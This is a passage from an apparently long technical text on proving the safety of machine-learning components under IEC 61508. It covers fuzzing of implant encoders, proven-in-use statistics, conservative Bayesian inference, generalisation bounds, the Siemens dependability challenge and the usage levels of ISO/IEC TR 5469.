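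The search method, fuzzing, starts from a few inputs and keeps changing them at random. The program shifted, rotated, blurred or brightened images, ran the encoder on each result and recorded every output that broke a limit. It kept a changed image as a new starting point only if the image increased coverage. The team tried five measures of neuron coverage, six new measures based on inputs or outputs, and four simple strategies without any coverage measure, all with the same computing time. The two best measures both used outputs. One increases when an image brings a safety quantity, such as charge, to a level no earlier image reached. The other increases when an image produces new values of amplitude, frequency or duration. With these two, the search found more violations, and more varied ones, than with neuron coverage.

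The team then searched six retinal and three cortical encoders. The original retinal encoder, which its developers had trained without safety limits, produced more than 500,000 violations. Later versions did much better, but a penalty in training sometimes reduced one kind of violation and increased another. For example, a penalty on pulse duration led to fewer violations of the charge limit but more violations of the limit on total current. All three cortical encoders produced violations.

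The 500,000 violations don't give a failure rate, because the program was searching for violations and counted slight variations of one image separately. One of the simple strategies kept altering whichever image had already caused the most violations and produced a huge number of nearly identical violations. Not every violation would harm a patient, since existing implants have firmware or hardware that limits unsafe pulses. The study does show that the encoders can break the limits, which is enough to reject an encoder without such protection. The method also requires limits that a program can check from the output alone. A similar search for missed pedestrians would require knowing where the pedestrians are.

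### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two of the retinal encoders had almost the same validation loss (the average error on images held back from training), at 0.0625 and 0.0628. The designers had capped the pulse frequency in the second encoder, and it reduced impossible pulses more than any other variant. Someone who compared only the losses would have judged the two encoders equally good.

These encoders were designed to differ, but networks with the same design, training program and data set can also score equally well yet behave differently on other inputs. Machine learning researchers call this problem underspecification.

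Suppose that in all of the tank's records the liquid level rises whenever the inflow does. One network's output may depend mainly on inflow, while the output of a second network, trained from different starting parameters, may depend mainly on level. Both score equally well on held-back records because the two readings rise together there too. If the operators later begin to drain liquid continuously, the level stays low while gas accumulates, so the second network leaves the inlet open.

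The developer needs tests in which inflow and level move separately, and must know the plant well enough to think of them. A larger test set from the same records would not help. Underspecification also means that test results apply to one particular set of parameters. If the developer retrains the network, even on the same data, it may behave differently in conditions the records don't cover, and the old tests provide little evidence about its behaviour there.

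### How long must a component run without failure?

Suppose a component fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. It then runs for T hours without failing with probability e^(−λT). If T is long enough to make this probability 5 per cent, a component as bad as λ would most likely have failed by then. An assessor who has seen no failure can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ. For any confidence level C, setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C gives

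T = −ln(1 − C) / λ.

The numerator is 3.0 at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6 at 99 per cent. For a function that acts on demand, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For small p this is almost the same formula, and the 3/n rule comes from it. The table gives the results of both formulas for the upper limit of each SIL, at 95 per cent confidence.

| SIL | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours | Years for a single unit | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands |
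|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,200 | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,420 | 10⁻³ | 2,995 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 342 | 10⁻² | 299 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 | 10⁻¹ | 29 |

An argument based on such a record is called "proven in use". Annex D of IEC 61508-7 gives "initial guidelines" for applying these statistical methods to existing software and warns that only people competent in statistical analysis should use them.

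Braband and Schäbe give 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours for SIL 4, which agrees with the table, but 3 × 10⁶ for SIL 1, which is ten times the table's figure. Each SIL covers a band of failure rates, and they seem to have used the strict end of the band for SIL 1 but the lenient end for SIL 4. The strict end for SIL 1 is 10⁻⁶ per hour, for which the formula requires 3 × 10⁶ hours. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that the minimum for SIL 1 is one dangerous failure in 100,000 operating hours. The formula requires only 3 × 10⁵ hours for that rate. The strict end for SIL 4 would require 3 × 10⁹ hours.

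A good component can easily fail this kind of demonstration. If its true failure rate is a tenth of the limit, it has a 74 per cent chance (e^(−0.3)) of running for 3/λ hours without a failure. About one in four such components will fail at least once, and the assessor must then ask for more hours, because a single failure raises the total required at 95 per cent confidence from 3.0/λ to 4.7/λ.

When there have been many failures, an engineer can estimate the failure rate directly by dividing the number of failures by the operating hours. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives the example of 10,000 devices that run for a year, about 100 million hours in total, with ten failures among them. The estimated rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, but an assessor who wanted 95 per cent confidence would have to use 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

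*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* works through a test that permits some failures. The developer of a car's camera system must show with 99.99 per cent confidence that it misses at most 0.2 per cent of stop signs, and has 100,000 test images with stop signs. A network exactly at the limit would miss 200 of them on average, so to reach the required confidence, the developer can accept the network only if it misses fewer than 149. If it missed none, about 4,600 images would be enough.

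### What the count assumes

All these numbers assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 100,000 images show 2,000 stop signs in 50 successive frames each, and the network either finds a sign in all 50 frames or misses it in all of them. The developer then has only 2,000 independent cases. If there were no misses, the 3/n rule would give a limit of 0.0015 at 95 per cent confidence, rather than the 0.00003 obtained by treating every image as an independent case.

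They also assume that the sample comes from the operational profile, and that the profile stays as it was. The stop sign example covers public roads in Germany. Sometimes a car will cross into France, or the authorities will change the design of the sign. Nobody can test all such cases, so the calculation assumes that the network always fails outside its intended conditions. If p is the upper limit from the test and q the probability of being outside those conditions, the overall limit is

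p(1 − q) + q.

If q = 0.0005, the test has to support a limit of 0.0015 instead of 0.002, so the number of misses permitted in 100,000 images falls from just under 150 to about 105. The value of q depends partly on expert judgement, because past data cannot show how often the world will change.

A component can safely collect operating hours in shadow mode, where it runs alongside the real system without controlling it. But its inputs then come from a plant run by another controller. If the tank's network closed the inlet earlier than the old trip does, then once in control it would receive readings that never occurred during the shadow run.

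Somebody also has to notice every failure. If the network leaves the inlet open during an overpressure event, the mechanical relief valve may open and relieve the pressure, and perhaps nobody will ask why the network did not act. If staff notice only half the failures, a record with no known failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate that is twice as high. In shadow mode, someone has to establish the right answer for each case before counting errors.

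Finally, the component must not change while it accumulates operating hours. If 10,000 copies of a network run continuously, they accumulate 3 × 10⁸ hours in about 3.4 years, which would support SIL 4 if no copy failed. But if the developer retrains the network every three months, each version accumulates at most about 2.2 × 10⁷ hours. The lowest upper limit on the failure rate that this can support for any version is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is SIL 2, however many years the fleet runs.

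The developer can recover some of the lost evidence by storing the inputs and running each new version on them. The test is fair only if those inputs were not used in the retraining. Developers usually retrain to learn from recent data, so they have to choose which records to use for training and which to keep for the test.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

The hours in the table are feasible at SIL 1 and, for products with many copies, at SIL 2, but rarely at SIL 4. Critical functions in airliners have a failure rate limit of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating this would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or 342,000 years for a single unit. Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this difficulty well known in 1993.

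A Bayesian calculation gives the same message in another form. Someone with no opinion about λ might treat all its values as equally plausible. After T hours without failure, the probability that the component will survive another t hours is then

∫ T e^(−λT) · e^(−λt) dλ = T / (T + t),

where the integral runs over all positive λ. After one year without failure, the chance of getting through a second year is one half. For a 99 per cent chance, the component must already have run for 99 years. Failure-free operation therefore supports confident predictions only for periods much shorter than the record itself.

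Accelerated testing in simulation can supply more hours, but the simulator has to reproduce both the operational profile and the inputs that trigger rare failures. The other option is to question the assumption that nothing is known about the failure rate before testing, since an assessor who has followed a component's development already has an opinion about it.

### Shortening the test with prior evidence

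An assessor can put earlier knowledge into a Bayesian prior, but nobody knows enough to specify a complete one. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that a flat prior is not a safe substitute, because it adds unjustified assumptions and can make the result too optimistic when failures are rare or absent. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only part of the prior and then calculates the least favourable complete prior consistent with that part.

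An assessor's partial statement might give an upper limit on the average failure probability, a degree of confidence that this probability lies below some value, or a degree of confidence that the component never fails.

For the tank, the network's share of the failure budget allowed it to miss at most one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002. Suppose the assessor has studied how the developer collected the data, trained the network and verified it, and has confidence θ that the network misses at most one demand in 5,000, or 0.0002. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly 0.0002, because a good network gains least from a test if it is as bad as the assessor's statement permits. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above 0.002, where an unacceptable network has the best chance of passing. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the network meets its limit is at least

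θ(0.9998)ⁿ / (θ(0.9998)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.998)ⁿ).

The table gives the number of failure-free demands that raise this confidence to 95 per cent.

| Confidence before the test (θ) | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 415 |
| 0.8 | 865 |
| 0.5 | 1,634 |
| 0.1 | 2,854 |
| No prior, formula for n above | 1,497 |

An assessor who is 90 per cent confident before testing needs almost three-quarters less testing than the ordinary formula requires, but one who is only 50 per cent confident needs more. The amounts are equal when prior confidence is about 56 per cent. The comparison with the formula is rough because the two kinds of confidence have different meanings.

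The prior evidence also has to support a stricter limit than the required one. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident only that the network meets the required limit of 0.002. Under the least favourable prior, acceptable networks are then exactly at the limit and unacceptable ones are immediately above it. No number of tests can distinguish them, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 90 per cent.

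So the saving depends on where θ comes from, which is the weakest part of the proposal. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving it from the work at each stage of development, and divide the network's error into three parts. Training reduces the gap between the network and the best network with the same architecture. The choice of architecture reduces the gap between that network and the best possible classifier. The last part remains even for the best possible classifier, because people label some inputs differently. Zhao and colleagues regard the goal of development as reducing the first two parts to zero. But this division doesn't show how to get a value for θ, such as 0.9, from a well-run training process. Mathematical bounds on a network's error might provide one, if they are tight enough.

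Conservative inference also relies on most of the assumptions behind the simple count. The published theorems assume that demands are independent and that the component and its profile stay constant. Zhao and colleagues expect dependence between demands to matter little if failures are rare, though they want further study, and they call changes in the profile a major challenge. They also describe putting a system with too little evidence into service under restrictions, which the operator relaxes as the operating record grows. For the tank, the old pressure trip could stay in place until the network had handled its 415 demands.

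### Adding tests around each known case

Most real records are of ordinary cases, and a developer can make many more test inputs by altering them slightly. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine such local tests with the operational profile. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the space of inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer.
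2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in cell i, by smoothing the recorded data into a continuous distribution.
3. Draw random inputs in each cell and find the share λᵢ that the network gets wrong.
4. Add up the products, λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ, and calculate how uncertain the sum is.

If one input in 1,000 falls in a certain cell and the network misclassifies 2 per cent of the inputs in that cell, the cell adds 0.00002 to the failure probability. The first step relies on the observation that, in common image collections, images of different classes are always at least a certain distance apart. The third step counts errors against the correct answer because a classifier can be perfectly stable and still be wrong, for example if it answers "dog" to every input.

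The main example comes from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set for researchers. The inputs are points in a square, and the points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest two points of different classes are 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. They also tried two artificial data sets, one sparse and one dense.

| Data set | Cells | Error on test data | Estimate from the four steps | Upper bound, 97.5% confidence |
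|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Mobility challenge | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.00489 | 0.00490 |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.00829 | 0.00832 |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.00525 | 0.00525 |

In all three cases the upper bound is lower than the error on the test data, and for the sparse data it is about a tenth of that error. If the test data represent real use, the method is much too optimistic. Part of the cause may lie in cells without any recorded point, where the correct answer is unknown and the method settles it by a vote among the network's own predictions. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the vote treats the wrong answer as correct and the cell appears to be free of errors. Dong and colleagues state the assumption behind the vote, that the network beats random guessing in every cell, but the dangerous case for a protection function is a region of unrecorded inputs where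 the network is always wrong. Smoothing the profile may also move some probability away from the difficult boundary between the classes.

The printed upper bounds have a further problem. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. For the Siemens data, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002 and the bound should be about 0.0088. The printed bound matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation rather than the variance. Even 0.0088 is only half the error on the test data.

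Images require a different procedure because they have too many cells. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, have 784 pixels each, and splitting the range of every pixel in two would create about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images to a few features, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and test the area around randomly selected known images. This took 0.43 seconds per cell for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The result covers only inputs close to images the developer already has.

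All versions of the method also need records that follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues concede that the records may not, because developers usually collect balanced training data, with plenty of examples of every class, even those that are rare in use.

### A separate count for each situation

A network's failure rate usually depends on conditions such as light and weather, and a single average doesn't show this variation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate count for each combination of conditions. They assume that the failure probability is roughly constant within a combination, such as rain at night, so the usual statistics apply. They then calculate an overall figure by weighting each combination by how often it occurs.

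The method expresses each count in subjective logic, which divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). Uncertainty is 1 before there are any data and shrinks as data accumulate. If the system cannot determine which situation it is in, it divides the observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the chance of rain is 80 per cent, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather.

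Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cycles in eight situations whose failure rates they had set. The estimates approached the true rates and remained uncertain in the rare situations, as they should. They then trained an object detector, YOLOv12, on a large collection of driving images and counted how many people it found in the 10,000 validation images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
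|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Overall, the detector appears to find about two people in three, with almost no statistical uncertainty, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22. Herd and colleagues treat this condition as needing more data before it can be judged, which seems too lenient. If the detector found people in fog as often as in clear daylight, the chance of it finding 5 or fewer of 22 would be less than 1 in 10,000. The evidence is weaker if the 22 people appear together in a few images, but it still points to a real weakness.

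When the team weighted the situations by their frequency in the same data, the overall share was necessarily 0.653 again, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. The separate counts become more useful when the profile changes. If one person in ten appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the expected share would be 0.61, and the developer could calculate this without a new test.

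Separate counts for each situation depend on correct labels, so labelling errors can easily distort them where data are scarce. The team imitated such errors by moving some clear-day cases into the foggy group. They report that the foggy estimate became too optimistic, but that its uncertainty grew, so the method did not become overconfident. By their own formula, however, extra cases can only reduce the uncertainty. If 1 per cent of the clear-day cases landed in the foggy group, the estimated share would double to about 0.51, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

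The experiment also counts every missed person equally, whether close to the car or far away and half hidden. The results therefore do not measure how often the car would hit someone, and a miss rate of a third cannot be compared directly with a SIL.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of situations grows quickly. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 situations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses at most 1 per cent of people in every situation, a developer would need 299 test cases without a miss in each, or almost 18 million altogether. The developer would still have no count of test cases for a situation that nobody had thought of.

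## Can learning theory guarantee a low enough error rate?

Black-box tests need data that the developer has kept out of training. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well programs learn from examples, offers a way to use the training data instead. Its main tool is the generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on a learned component's error rate on new data from the same source, at a stated confidence level. A developer could enter this limit in the failure budget without any scientific theory of the component. But for large networks, the limits calculated from training data are usually too high to support any SIL.

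### What a generalisation bound contains

In the typical form given by Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, a bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ and reads

true error ≤ measured error + margin.

The true error is the probability that the component answers the next input wrongly. The measured error is the share of n known samples that it gets wrong. The margin grows as δ gets smaller and as the family of functions from which training chose the component gets more complex. It shrinks as n increases. At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05.

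The usual bounds are distribution-free, meaning they hold for an operational profile of any shape, provided the samples are drawn independently from that profile.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) equates the true error with IEC 61508's probability of failure on demand. This is right only if every input is a demand. The tank network that always answers "leave open" has an error rate of about 0.00002, yet it misses every demand. The bound has to be calculated on a sample of demands, and the tank has only one demand a year.

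### 3,000 samples or 1.5 million

Suppose the target is an error rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, and the developer has frozen the classifier before drawing the test samples. Training can no longer influence the result, so complexity drops out of the margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, then gives

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Reducing the margin to 0.001 takes about 1.5 million samples, and the classifier must classify all of them correctly because the margin alone equals the target error rate. If the measured error is 0.0005, the developer needs 6 million samples.

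The count of error-free demands from the previous section gives a very different answer: about 3,000 samples without an error support the same claim.

Both calculations are correct, but Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound here because its margin has to be wide enough for an error rate near one half, where the measured rate varies most by chance. With 3,000 samples and a true error rate of 0.001, the probability of seeing no errors is about 5 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that this probability is at most e^(−2 × 3,000 × 0.001²), or 99.4 per cent, which is too weak to be useful to an assessor.

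The waste gets worse as the target gets stricter.

| Target error rate | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality, no errors | Samples by direct count, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 million | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 150 million | 29,956 |

Each tenfold reduction in the error limit requires a hundred times as many samples in the first column of sample sizes and ten times as many in the second. The direct count can also allow for a few errors. Ten errors in 17,000 samples support a limit of 0.001, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 0.01 for the same result.

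### Why training data give looser bounds

If the developer has no fresh samples and wants to use the errors on the training records, neither calculation applies, because training selected the classifier for its low error on those same records. If the classifier was selected from M possible functions, one of them may have had a low error on those records by chance. The bound must therefore hold for all M functions at once, and the simplest way to ensure this is to replace ln(1/δ) with ln M + ln(1/δ).

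A computer usually stores each parameter in 32 bits, so a network with d parameters can take at most 2^(32d) forms, and ln M is about 22d. Braband and Schäbe's simple network with two inputs and ten units has 40 parameters. Even if it classifies every training record correctly, it needs about 890,000 records to support a limit of 0.001, whereas a test on fresh samples needs 3,000. The vancomycin network, with roughly 9,000 parameters, needs 200 million training records. For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training records, the Hoeffding margin is about 15, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

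The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is one better measure of complexity than a count of bits. It is the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. Kaindl and Kramer report that bounds based on such measures also fail for deep networks, even though these networks often do well on new data. A large network can reproduce almost any set of labels, and a bound based only on the family of functions must hold even when the labels are arbitrary.

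Newer bounds depend on the particular trained network. One, by Arora and colleagues, is based on how far the network can be compressed. Another is based on how much its error rises when its parameters are changed slightly. As of 2020, Kaindl and Kramer found that the compression bound was still orders of magnitude above the measured error, though it ranked networks in roughly the right order. They suggest that such bounds could already help a developer choose between candidates, but a ranking does not show whether a network meets its failure budget. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) gives a more recent example of a loose bound. In its experiments, existing classification bounds were adapted to limit the error on a particular input, a use for which they were not designed, and the resulting bound on misclassification risk was above 99 per cent.

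Better mathematics may well tighten these bounds, but at 95 per cent confidence no distribution-free bound on the overall error can go below 2/n, where n is the number of records in the sample. Consider a set of inputs with a total probability of 2/n. About 13.5 per cent of samples contain no input from this set. Without further assumptions, the data then contain no information about the right answer for these inputs, so a learner can only guess and may be wrong half the time. The error is then at least 2/n in nearly 7 per cent of samples, which exceeds the 5 per cent that 95 per cent confidence allows. A target error of 0.001 therefore requires at least 2,000 records, whatever the method.

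*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024) reports a similar limit for a program that learns to reject another system's wrong answers. The paper's bound on the chance of catching a wrong answer is tight, so only extra information about the distribution can improve it.

### From the bound to the hazard analysis

Kaindl and Kramer want to use a generalisation bound in the safety verification of the whole system. The developer prepares data and trains the component, then estimates its error probability in controlled experiments and calculates a bound. If the bound is too high, the developer adds data and starts again. Once it is low enough, the developer uses it in the hazard analysis, together with the probability that the computer running the component breaks down. The resulting hazard rate must not exceed the tolerable rate.

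In the tank's failure budget, the hardware uses 0.008 and leaves 0.002 for the network. If the network's bound is 0.002, the accident frequency is

1 per year × (0.008 + 0.002) × 1/10 = 1 per 1,000 years,

as required. If the best available bound is 0.05, the same calculation gives one accident in 172 years, even if the network is in fact excellent.

Kaindl and Kramer call this more ambitious than current practice, since IEC 61508-3 does not require anyone to quantify the failure probability of new software. They present it as a vision and describe their use of statistics as partly heuristic. One reason is that the loop can undermine the bound. Developers would add "edge cases" (rare and difficult inputs), so the training data would no longer follow the operational profile. Kaindl and Kramer say that this needs care. Drawing a separate test sample from the operational profile would solve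 this problem.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate network will pass. A developer whose networks never meet the target still has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing each round. Over ten rounds with fresh samples, the chance of passing at least once can reach 40 per cent. Dividing δ by ten keeps that overall chance to at most 5 per cent, but each round then needs about 77 per cent more error-free samples.

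The developer also has to decide whether to count δ, the chance that the limit is wrong, against the budget. In the Gaussian example, Braband and Schäbe added it to the error rate. Under that rule, 95 per cent confidence is too low for the tank, because a δ of 0.05 is 25 times the network's entire share of 0.002. If the developer split the 0.002 evenly between the error rate and δ, the network would have to handle 6,905 demands without an error, instead of 1,497.

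A bound doesn't cover inputs from a different distribution, so Kaindl and Kramer borrow the idea of an applicability domain from chemical risk assessment. A model may interpolate between known cases but not extrapolate beyond them, and it should give no output outside its domain. They compare a component's error rates in different contexts to hardware failure rates at different temperatures. A Californian highway and an old Italian city might each need their own distribution, or even their own part of the model.

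Bensalem and colleagues develop the idea of declining to answer. They think a network's failures are too easy to find for the network to be guaranteed on its own, so they add a safety monitor that sorts recorded inputs into boxes according to the network's internal features. The monitor accepts the network's answer if the new input falls in a box where the network has been right, and rejects it if the network has been wrong there. Hoeffding's inequality or a PAC analysis limits the error within each box, and a separate calculation limits how often an input falls outside all of them. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two into one guarantee to future work. Dividing the records among boxes also weakens the limit for each box. With 100 fresh records and no errors in a box, the upper limit on its error rate is 3 per cent by direct count, or 12 per cent by Hoeffding's inequality.

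Christensen and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds in its concept paper. Their own collision-avoidance system does not need such a bound, because its output has already been compared with the reference table at every grid point. An exhaustive comparison of this kind is not possible for a component that reads camera images.

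### A research challenge on the unit square

In a 2020 talk, Braband proposed a research challenge that he thought might be decisive for machine learning in safety-related systems. Siemens Mobility turned the idea into a student competition the following year. Its call for entries, *Artificial Intelligence Dependability Assessment* (2021), offered 10,000 euros in prizes and stated that no machine learning application had yet been certified to make safety decisions on its own.

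Siemens describes the task as a game between an assessor and a safety expert. The assessor secretly chooses a region S of the unit square and a probability distribution P, then draws n points from P. Points inside S are red and all others are green. The expert sees only the coloured points and must supply a classifier and a trustworthy upper limit on the probability that it will misclassify the next point. As with a traffic light, mistaking red for green may cause an accident, while mistaking green for red only causes delay.

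The game removes most of the difficulties of real projects. It has only two inputs, all labels are correct, the points are independent, the distribution never changes, and the two colours do not overlap. The target for dangerous errors was 1 in 1,000, which is modest by the standards of railway signalling. Siemens conceded that the problem probably had no satisfactory solution without further assumptions. It let the teams make such assumptions if they justified them, for which they could use plausibility, physical properties or statistical tests.

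Teams of up to three students received three data sets and had about eleven weeks. The jury, which included Braband, received 32 entries from 18 universities in 15 countries, covering almost every known type of model. The teams then had to classify further points whose colours they did not know.

No team gave a theoretical argument that met the target. In more than half of cases, the classifier did worse on the new points than its team had predicted. A few teams met the target in practice or came close, but some did so by calling so many green points red that the system would have been unusable. Support vector machines and neural networks both produced good results, and neither was clearly better.

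One entry, from RWTH Aachen, shows how far the teams were from the target. The students trained a neural network with a cost function that penalised dangerous errors more heavily, and made it default to the safer answer when its classification was uncertain. In *Siemens Mobility’s AI Dependability Assessment Challenge*, they claim misclassification rates of at most 15.23, 8.63 and 5.45 per cent on the three data sets, but say these figures are not guaranteed. The lowest rate is more than 50 times the target, although it may include harmless errors.

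### Did the teams assume too little?

Braband noticed that almost all the teams avoided making additional assumptions, even obvious ones. In his example data set, for instance, the points look evenly spread over the square, which a team could have tested statistically. Some teams did not even use the assumptions they had been given, such as the clean separation of the colours. Many also chose confidence levels well above 95 per cent. He offers these observations as speculation about the causes.

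Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 per cent multiplies the number of error-free samples needed by only 2.3 and the Hoeffding margin by only 1.5.

Sample size matters more, but the published figures conflict. The German text of Braband's results gives 1,000 to 50,000 points per data set, the English text gives 1,000 to 10,000, and Siemens's description of the task gives no sizes. At either maximum, a team could have set aside 3,000 points for a final test. A team with only 1,000 points could not have demonstrated the target error rate this way, since even 1,000 fresh points without an error support it at only 63 per cent confidence.

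Braband blames the classical bounds, in which the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size even if there are no errors, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times the data. This is true of Hoeffding's inequality but not of the direct count. For the largest data set, the harder part was probably building a classifier good enough to pass. A classifier that makes a dangerous error on 1 in 2,000 points, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of making none on 3,000 points.

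Braband is right that a proof needs assumptions, but the one he names, that the points are evenly spread, would probably not have been enough, because it doesn't show where red ends and green begins. With 10,000 evenly spread points, neighbours are about 0.01 apart. If the boundary between the colours has a length of 1, the right colour is uncertain in a strip that covers roughly 1 per cent of the square, ten times the target. An assumption about the shape of the boundary would help far more. If a team knew that the boundary was a straight line, a few thousand points would fix its position closely enough. But the points can confirm that it is straight only to within the width of that strip, so the team would need some other reason to believe it.

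If the teams had calculated valid upper limits at 95 per cent confidence, new data should have contradicted at most about one in 20 of them. Braband says that many teams were careless about conditions such as independence. That explains why so many predictions were too optimistic better than a shortage of assumptions does, since assuming too little makes a limit too high. Some teams may also have submitted a best guess instead of an upper limit, and a good guess is too low about half the time.

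The competition is fair evidence that the methods students commonly learn do not produce a valid safety argument, even under unusually favorable conditions, but much weaker evidence that no such argument exists. Braband has kept secret how the data were generated so that others can still try the problem, which also prevents anyone from designing a solution around the answer. But outsiders can't check whether the points were evenly spread, how complicated the boundary was, or whether any method could have met the target with the data provided.

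### A later attempt

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) used one of the data sets as the running example for the cell-by-cell method that Dong and colleagues later extended. The method gave an upper limit of 0.49 per cent on the network's error rate. That is well below the network's error on the test data but still nearly five times the competition's target. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team counted both kinds of error and the target covered only the dangerous kind.

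They estimated the distribution by replacing each point with a bell curve of width 0.2 and adding up the curves, and found the highest density near the middle of the square, where the colours meet. Braband thought an even spread was obvious in his example, so specialists can disagree about an assumption that one of them finds obvious, even when there are only two inputs and the data can be plotted. If the two data sets are the same, the smoothing may have created the peak. Near the edges, much of each bell curve falls outside the square, so evenly spread points would appear to have 98 per cent of their true density at the centre but only 25 per cent at the corners.

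Zhao and colleagues admit that they had to make strong assumptions, but doubt that any other method could be as rigorous with weaker ones. They also acknowledge that using the network's vote to decide the right colour in empty cells fails wherever the network does worse than chance. They suggest finding those regions and paying people to label points there. In the competition, only the assessor could have supplied those labels.

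## What do the standards written for AI accept as evidence?

Standards and reports on machine learning accept several kinds of evidence. If established science explains what a component does, the developer may be able to follow IEC 61508 as it stands. For other components, the documents describe further methods, including statistical tests and checks on the training process, but they mostly leave the developer and the assessor to decide how much evidence is enough.

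The main general document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC published in January 2024. Germany's standards body adopted it in July 2025. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance and sets no requirements. Ladkin points out that courts and other outside organisations may still read such a document as the profession's view of how things should be done.

### Three uses of AI

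TR 5469 covers three relationships between AI and safety functions. A learned component may carry out the safety function, as when the tank's network closes the inlet valve. A conventional safety function may protect equipment that AI controls, as when an ordinary pressure trip protects a tank with a learned controller. Engineers may also use AI to design or develop a safety function, for example to write the trip's program.

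IEC 61508 recognises an order of priority for reducing risk: first designing the hazard out, then adding protective devices, then informing the users. TR 5469 deals only with protective devices, so it has no method for assessing, for example, a stronger tank wall designed by an AI program.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The report classifies applications along two axes. One is the usage level, which describes how the AI can affect safety. The table shows how the six usage levels apply to the tank.

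| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A network closes the inlet valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A learned diagnostic warns staff that the valve is closing slowly |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the trip's program |
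| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool writes the program for an alarm that only informs the operator |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A learned controller holds the ordinary pressure |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network forecasts gas sales on a separate computer |

Level C is easy to underestimate because a component at this level can make accidents more frequent even when the protection is unchanged. If the learned controller closed the outlet valve by mistake twice a year instead of once, the tank would have an accident every 500 years instead of every 1,000. Whether a diagnostic is rated A2 can also depend on its role. A warning that only supplements regular valve tests matters less than one that staff rely on to find a stuck valve.

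The technology class describes how well existing methods can deal with the component:

- Class I: developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but other available methods can supply the missing assurance.
- Class III: nobody can name a set of methods that would do so.

The class therefore depends on the safety function and its SIL, not only on the type of algorithm. A network without any supporting theory could be in class II for a SIL 1 function, where 29 representative demands without a failure support the limit at 95 per cent confidence. The same network could be in class III for a SIL 4 function, which requires almost 30,000 such demands and may receive only one a year. The label "class II network" is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the supplier also names the function and its SIL.

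### How far does known science help?

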